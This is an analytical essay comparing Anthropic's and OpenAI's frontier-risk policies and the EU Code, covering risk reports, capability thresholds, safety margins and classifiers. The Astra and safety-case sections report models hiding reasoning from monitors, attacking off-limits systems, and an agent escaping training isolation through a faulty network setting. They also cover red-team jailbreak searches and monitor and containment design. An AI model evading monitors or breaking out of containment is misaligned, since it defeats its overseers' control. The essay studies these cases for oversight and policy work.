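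The first version also had a safety margin, which required tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached the dangerous level. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this, and the second version dropped the figure. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the sixfold figure, but the immaturity of the tests is also the best reason to have a margin.

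Anthropic's policy also set thresholds for the automation of AI research. A model would cross one of them if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the threshold.

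### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standard is now in the industry-wide part, under which a developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard unilaterally, but it promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do.

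Anthropic's main new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of catastrophe, the report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how to act on it. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve it.

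Anthropic's policy has no fixed deployment threshold. The acceptable risk can rise with the expected benefits or with the recklessness of competitors, and the policy sets no numerical cap on it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on the company's policy page in December. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

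The timing of the reports also keeps them from serving as a condition for release. Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. When Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the policy doesn't specify how low the risk has to be.

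### How a Risk Report arrives at "low"

The first report, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), rated four dangers in words. The risk from automated research was "very low". Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation and help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons were both "very low but not negligible". The rating for novel weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, so no later event short of a catastrophe could show that a rating was wrong by a factor of ten.

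The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, gives a more explicit argument about *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. The argument divides misalignment into kinds Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across most situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

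Eight claims then support low values for these factors. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that it would probably catch a model trying to copy itself out of the company's control.

Multiplying the three factors makes the total small, but it also multiplies any errors in them. If each factor is twice as large as Anthropic thinks, the risk is eight times as large. The errors could easily occur together, because several claims depend on the models being bad at hiding things. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company acknowledges this dependence. A model that could hide its reasoning would undermine the tests and the monitoring at once, just as a shared fault undermined the flow meters at Braidwood.

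According to Mowshowitz, the eight claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The higher rating works like a safety margin expressed in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the change from "very low". The change didn't lead Anthropic to slow development broadly. The company planned to keep Model 2, its most capable model, for internal use, but Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal work.

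The August report also showed that an earlier estimate had clearly been too optimistic. In February, Anthropic had counted filters that block questions about biological weapons among its protections. It later found that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The extra risk may have been slight, because contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public. But the February estimate relied on a safeguard that wasn't working for all users, and no test of the model's abilities would have revealed that failure.

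### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed parts of both reports. In May 2026, it judged that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its "very low" rating, citing weaknesses in the argument and in how Anthropic interpreted its evidence (METR, 2026). METR was criticizing the reasoning, so the rating could still have been right.

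In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered.

The threshold itself is hard to measure. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if AI progress is running at double its earlier pace and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The baselines differ somewhat, so this estimate doesn't settle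 whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. But the range includes values both below and above 2, so the outcome depends on the decision rule. A company that must show it is below the threshold would fail to do so, while one that acts only when sure it is above would carry on.

Anthropic had also reworded the threshold twice in less than five months. The second change specified that a steady overall pace of progress doesn't meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI. One argument for this is that steady progress is less alarming than accelerating progress. Mowshowitz nevertheless expects AI companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should honour thresholds even then, because their purpose was to commit companies in advance.

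Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR had access only to Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR saw far more information in a second project, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, so the public has a second opinion but can check little of the reasoning behind it.

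### Why Anthropic gave up the gate

The old policy specified in advance some decisions that a worse estimate would change. Under the new policy, a worse rating can change a release only if people with the power or influence to act on it read it and do so. Those people are the chief executive, the board, at least 200 employees who see the unredacted report, regulators and customers.

Anthropic's main argument for this design is that the total danger depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped and others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

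Another argument is that a report's writers have less reason to understate risk if the report can't stop a release. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The German banks whose capital requirements depended on their own risk models had a similar incentive, and they underestimated risk. The disclosure about the filters is some evidence for the argument. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. Some incentive to understate risk remains, because a bad rating could still frighten customers or invite regulation.

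Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses sends a credible signal of danger, and they doubt people would react the same way if it reported that the risk was too high but justified deploying anyway. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

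On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company without a binding gate can therefore still hold back, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI progress. This is consistent with the collective argument, since a law would bind his competitors too.

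### Acceptance criteria and the safety margin in the EU Code

Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, as have OpenAI and Google, while Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and names four risks that every developer must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each of these, the developer must define measurable *risk tiers*. It must base them on what a model can do, and may also use how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The developer must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if it has judged each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before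 going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model.

The developer must also leave a safety margin when it applies these criteria, much as the reactor rule did for errors in measured power. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The danger itself may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past.
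- The safeguards may fail, for instance because users get around them or someone switches them off.

Anthropic's filters are an example of the last kind, and its downgraded February verdict is the sort of past inaccuracy that should widen the next margin. But the Code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a figure, and the developer proposes what "appropriate" means, just as it proposes the tiers.

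| | Anthropic, versions 1 and 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer estimates | How close a model is to a dangerous capability | The risk left after safeguards, and the benefits | Each risk after safeguards, mainly by capability tier |
| Where the line lies | At capability thresholds set in advance | Where benefits no longer justify the risk | At tiers the developer defines and justifies |
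| Who bears the doubt | The developer | Whoever Anthropic's leaders decide | The developer, through a margin it sizes itself |
| Whether the estimate can stop a deployment | Yes, unless competitors are less careful | Only by choice, or in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes |

The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show in another way that it meets these duties. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover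 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### More certainty, more deployment

If the margin shrinks as uncertainty falls, better measurement allows a larger deployment, as it did for the reactors. Suppose a developer may run a risk of at most 1 per cent and estimates that each million users add 0.10 percentage points. The estimate could be off by half, so the developer adds a margin of that size and assumes 0.15 points per million. It can then serve 6.7 million users. The table compares a better test, which reduces the possible error to a tenth, with a safeguard that halves the risk per user.

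| | Users allowed | Actual risk if the estimate is right | Actual risk if the true figure is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.7 million | 0.67% | 1.33% |
| Better test | 9.1 million | 0.91% | 1.82% |
| Safeguard that halves the risk | 13.3 million | 0.67% | 1.33% |

The actual risk stays the same with the safeguard but rises by more than a third with the better test, though it remains within the limit if the estimate is right.

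In the last column, a developer that only claims to have reduced its error to a tenth gets the same 9.1 million users as one that really has, so developers can gain from false confidence. The Code's best defence against this is its requirement to consider how accurate earlier assessments were. But this works only with a record of estimates precise enough to be proved wrong, which ratings such as "very low" hardly provide.

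### Whether the limit or the estimate is more likely to fail

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that when an assessment puts a system's risk below a legal limit, the assessment is more likely to be wrong than the limit is to be too lax. If so, regulators would do better to check estimates than to argue over the exact limit.

A small calculation shows when this holds. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent. Nine in ten assessments that show compliance are accurate, and those systems run at the limit. In the tenth case the assessors have missed something and the risk is really 5 per cent. The average risk is:

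0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 per cent

The wrong assessments account for about 85 per cent of the average. Halving the legal limit would reduce the average to 0.55 per cent, and halving the number of wrong assessments would reduce it to 0.35 per cent.

The conclusion depends on the limit being strict and large errors being fairly common. If only one assessment in a hundred were wrong, the average risk would be 0.15 per cent, and two thirds of it would come from risk the law allows. A good track record would therefore weaken Redwood's argument, as would a lenient limit or serious harms that the law doesn't cover. But the early record supports the argument. Within six months of the February report, METR had found one of the four ratings poorly supported, and Anthropic had downgraded its verdict on another.

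Redwood also claims that convincing evidence of danger can make a developer willing to give up more for safety. The developer might accept a slower release, a more expensive safeguard or a less useful product. Measurement would then reduce the actual risk even without a gate.

But a test can also reassure a developer and lead it to give up less, and on average tests shouldn't raise or lower the developer's risk estimate. Better evidence therefore increases the sacrifice overall only if the developer was underestimating the risk or reacts more strongly to bad news than to good. The claim would look weak if companies kept receiving evidence of higher risk and changed nothing. Anthropic's decision in August not to slow down broadly, after raising its own risk rating, is weak evidence against the claim. The November pause supports the claim if evidence of rising risk prompted it, but the order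 of events alone doesn't establish that.

### Tests that are worth a gamble

A gate has its own weakness, because developers know about it and can exploit its errors. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyses how a regulator should test developers that want to pass. If developers know that the test sometimes passes models it should fail, those with borderline models will take it in the hope of passing by luck. To deter them, the regulator has to ensure that they expect to lose more than they gain by trying.

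Suppose approval is worth €1 billion to a developer and a model that breaks the rules still passes 5 per cent of the time. An attempt with such a model is worth €50 million on average, so a developer that knows its model is bad should still try if an attempt costs €10 million, but not if it costs €100 million. At the higher cost, a developer with a sound model that passes 90 per cent of the time still expects to gain €800 million.

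A pass is also weaker evidence that a model is sound when the test is cheap to take, because more developers of bad models apply. If the developers of 100 sound models and 500 bad ones all apply, about 90 sound models and 25 bad ones pass. More than a fifth of the approved models are then bad, even though the test catches 95 per cent of the bad ones. In the earlier example of 100 models, the share of dangerous ones was fixed, but here it depends partly on the price of the test.

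The theory works only if developers have a fair idea of whether their own models comply. A developer that mistakenly believes its dangerous model complies will pay the €100 million, so a regulator that found many dangerous models among the expensive applications would have reason to doubt that the price was separating them from compliant ones. A high price also excludes safe models with modest prospects, since a small company for which approval is worth €80 million would never apply.

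Under the EU Code, a developer pays no fee and mostly judges its own model, so the main deterrent is the fine or recall that could follow if the Commission later disagrees. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. If the Commission detected only one wrongful release in 20, the expected fine would be €75 million, far less than the €1 billion the release was worth. A recall could take away more of the gain, but only if the Commission found out that the developer's estimate was too low.

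## OpenAI's Astra and the finding that critical capability could not be ruled out

A rule that restricts developers whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous capability takes effect earlier than a fine for underestimating risk, which comes only after someone discovers the error. Because Anthropic could not rule out such a capability in Claude Opus 4, it released the model in May 2025 with tighter protection against theft and classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

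In August 2026 OpenAI had a similar doubt about Astra, an unreleased model. This time the danger was cyberattacks, and the company's rules covered the model's development as well as its release. OpenAI immediately paused some of its work on Astra. It released the model four weeks later, although further tests had confirmed the capability it was worried about.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, for instance by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

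A High model must have safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. One reason is that a model with Critical hacking skills could attack OpenAI's own systems.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
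- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework fixes capability levels in advance but sets no maximum probability of harm. OpenAI judges the acceptable risk for each model, and may release a dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

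The framework contained a stronger instruction for Critical models, which was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI had not yet specified them when it published this version in April 2025.

OpenAI had acted on a suspected risk before, announcing extra safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk.

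### From doubt to a finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement included no test scores.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra for risky behaviour whenever the model worked as an agent, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports Axios's suggestion that no leading AI company had previously slowed one of its models over cyber risk.

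Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the phrase "cannot rule out", but other reports dropped it. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the critical threshold. The next day, the headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) stated as fact that models had reached it.

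That statement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

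The doubt about Astra explains only part of this slowdown. OpenAI also cited a July security incident in which its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and it later tied the two-week halt to that incident. It linked narrower measures directly to Astra, applying its strictest security to all work with the model and extending monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools.

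On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first reported that it could not rule out Critical capability.

### What allowed the release

OpenAI might have released Astra because better tests lowered its estimate of the danger, because safeguards reduced the danger, or because it relaxed its rules.

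The capability tests raised the estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two trials in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. In one, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. In the other trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

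Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but its training data may have included information about those flaws. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

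Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar jump in ability, but in its tests Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges and never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. These failures don't disprove the successes in OpenAI's own trials, because a test shows only the minimum a model can do. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successes against two. It is debatable whether two is enough, and OpenAI chose the higher rating.

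The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows cover ability, where higher numbers mean more danger, and the last three cover safeguards and behaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaches of software like that used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
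| Manipulative requests for cyber help that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Demonstration attacks completed with ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Tests in which the model attacked off-limits systems | 55.4% | 0% |

The safeguards did improve. The share of manipulative requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, and further classifiers screen what gets through. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI wrote its fixed set of such requests to defeat earlier models and so expected those models to do badly on them.

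Four outside companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with attacks, which the company then blocked. Part of that search used about 200,000 hours of processor time, so an attacker with fewer resources would probably have struggled to repeat the search.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited who can use Astra's strongest abilities. Vetted security specialists can apply for a version called Daybreak Blue, which completed 92 per cent of the demonstration attacks that ordinary access almost always blocks. This restriction leaves much of the danger in place but gives fewer people the chance to misuse those abilities, and how well it works depends on the vetting.

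A separate safeguard is a monitor for harmful actions that Astra takes without any malicious user involved. It reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Because it runs alongside the model, damage can occur before it intervenes. It may also be easier to evade than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to.

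These figures don't establish that Astra is safer for the public than the model before it. If safeguards let through a fifth as many harmful requests, but each one does ten times as much damage because the model is more capable, the total risk doubles. OpenAI has published no estimate of how much more damage each request could do, or of the risk that remains after safeguards.

The definition of Critical did not change between April 2025 and the release. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but in September it still applied the old definition almost word for word.

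The instruction to halt development is harder to assess. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. It could argue that by setting those controls it had specified the missing safeguards and so met the condition. But the system card contains only a summary of an internal report on Astra's safeguards, not a general standard for Critical models that an outsider could compare them with. Within a month, OpenAI had in effect written the standard and judged that it had met it.

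OpenAI says the safeguards allowed the release. There is good evidence that it strengthened them, but the tests clearly did not rule out critical capability. OpenAI's leadership decided that the remaining risk was low enough, and the published evidence is not sufficient to determine whether that was correct.

The safeguards also let OpenAI do more, as Trammell's model of risk compensation would predict. The large training run, meant to produce future versions of Astra, could restart only with the safeguards in place. By 29 September Astra was also running Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Wider use and more capable models therefore offset some of the reduction in risk per use, though nobody has measured how much.

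### The incentive to build sharper tests

If restrictions apply until a test rules out critical capability, an inconclusive result leaves them in place, so a developer that believes its model is harmless has a reason to pay for a better test.

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, after it scored above the warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of those three, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the warning level of 80 per cent. But it had refused to answer many of them, and a model that refuses may still know the answer. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent.

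OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper bound and says that studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory may eventually change the rating. Such a study would measure the risk better than a set of questions, and a reassuring result could lead OpenAI to loosen the safeguards.

To see how that could affect risk, suppose that 30 of 100 models have a dangerous capability. Each of the 30 has a 2 per cent risk of causing a serious accident without strict safeguards and a 0.2 per cent risk with them, while the other 70 pose no risk. A developer may drop the safeguards from a model only if the chance that it has the capability is below 5 per cent.

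Without a test, all 100 models keep their safeguards and expected accidents are 0.06. A test that catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones changes nothing, because 12 of the 75 models that pass are dangerous, or 16 per cent. If the test catches 90 per cent, only 3 of the 66 models that pass are dangerous, or 4.5 per cent. The developer can now drop the safeguards from all 66:

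3 × 2% + 27 × 0.2% = 0.114 expected accidents

The sharper test nearly doubles the expected number of accidents, but it also frees 63 harmless models from unnecessary safeguards. That is a real benefit, because safeguards can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes do so, even when the work was unrelated to cybersecurity. Applying fewer safeguards is a reasonable trade if the rule's 5 per cent limit is reasonable and the test is as accurate as the developer believes.

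With Astra, sharper tests had the opposite result. The rule may have made that result easier to accept, because OpenAI had already taken on the duties of a Critical model on 7 August and confirming the rating three weeks later added little to them. Under a rule that restricts a developer only after tests prove a danger, the same finding would have brought new restrictions, giving the company a reason to stop looking.

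A rule that restricts a model unless critical capability can be ruled out also becomes more restrictive as models get better at the tests. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because its models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative. If every new model scores close to 100 per cent on a test, that test can no longer rule out critical capability in any of them, so a developer has to keep building harder tests or accept the restrictions.

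The weak point is deciding what result is enough to rule a capability out. OpenAI used four tests related to designing proteins and viruses to check whether Astra was Critical in biology. Astra scored below the warning level on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it needn't treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI set those levels itself, with advice from outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the best score from a version of Astra was 0.45 and the warning level was 0.75. If OpenAI had set the warning level at 0.4, the same score would have been a reason for doubt.

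OpenAI was cautious about what its cybersecurity tests meant and less cautious about its warning levels in biology. It may be right about both, since the biology scores were mostly far from the warning levels. Still, a developer that sets its own warning levels can loosen its standard for ruling out a capability without improving the test.

### Safety cases

By late September OpenAI wanted to require more than test scores before it continued training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes preparing structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used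 safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model can enter the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

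An argument of this kind joins measurement and mitigation. For a model in training, it might run as follows:

1. The model can't reach the internet from its isolated environment.
2. If it does get out, the monitor will notice.
3. Staff will then stop it before it does serious harm.

Each claim describes a safeguard, which adds nothing to the argument until someone has tested it. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A test matters only if it supports or undermines one of the claims. Requiring a test for each claim would make it harder for a developer to rely on a safeguard that wasn't working, as Anthropic did when its filters were off for contractors.

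An incident on 20 September tested all three claims. During training, an OpenAI agent exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot, so the isolation had failed. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August rules had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the response took several times longer than the rules allowed.

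OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the network. It also built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That answers only part of the third claim, because the 35 seconds don't include the time people need to decide that an alert is serious.

A safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk, and OpenAI has not published a numerical one. The company writes the argument, tests the safeguards and decides whether the result is good enough. The written argument would look the same whether or not its three claims fail independently, but the risk would differ. If each claim fails independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If the same skill lets a capable model defeat the isolation and hide from the monitor, the first two claims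 fail together, and the figure could be as high as one in 100.

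## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and a release made possible by safeguards

Astra was both more capable and better guarded than the model before it, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's decision to release it depended on the safeguards. The effect of safeguards is easier to see in a similar decision Anthropic made three months earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, one with strict safeguards for the public and one with fewer for a small number of approved organisations. Two months earlier, it had kept a slightly weaker model from the public because the safeguards weren't ready.

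### The restriction in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than its earlier models at attacking software. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic said it did not release the model generally because of its "large increase in capabilities". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

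According to the newsletter hybridhorizons, Anthropic said the decision to impose the restriction did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it still rated catastrophic risk as low. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its written rules required, which is the kind of restraint that Trammell's argument depends on.

Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it eventually wanted users to have models of this class, but would keep the restriction until it had safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In a later update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards.

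Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly in under three months; it took nine weeks.

### Classifiers and a weaker substitute

Fable 5 is the same trained model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to Glasswing partners only. The difference is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists as covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and the development of advanced AI.

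For cybersecurity, the screening has two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags suspicious ones. A separate language model then examines those, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they have arranged for a substitute.

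Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. That figure measures how rarely the classifiers disturb ordinary users, not what share of dangerous requests they catch. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and 5 per cent of sessions trigger a switch. Out of a million sessions, 50,000 would trigger a switch, and at most 100 of those would be malicious.

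Most of the blocked requests are therefore probably harmless, as Anthropic intended. It set the classifiers to block even requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, and called this a safety margin. The margin works like inspectors' guard bands, with doubtful cases decided against the user. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost everything at launch. One reason was an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist did better than all three pairs with one. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. A team designing a weapon could use the same kind of help.

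### What the classifiers hold back

Since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, Mythos 5's scores measure almost directly the ability that the classifiers keep from the public. Opus 4.8's scores show roughly the ability a Fable 5 user gets once the classifiers are triggered.

| Test, with safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
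| Progress towards full attacks on part of the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw and could use it to alter memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

The gap is very large for writing attacks on Firefox and small for reproducing known flaws. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so the 88.4 per cent overstates how often Mythos 5 would succeed against an ordinary user's browser. The other two models' results are overstated for the same reason.

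On ExploitBench, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns of work. Nobody was trying to evade them, so this result describes a careless attacker. Suppose that a more careful one gets a share b of Firefox attempts past the classifiers. The overall success rate is then:

8.8% + b × (88.4% − 8.8%)

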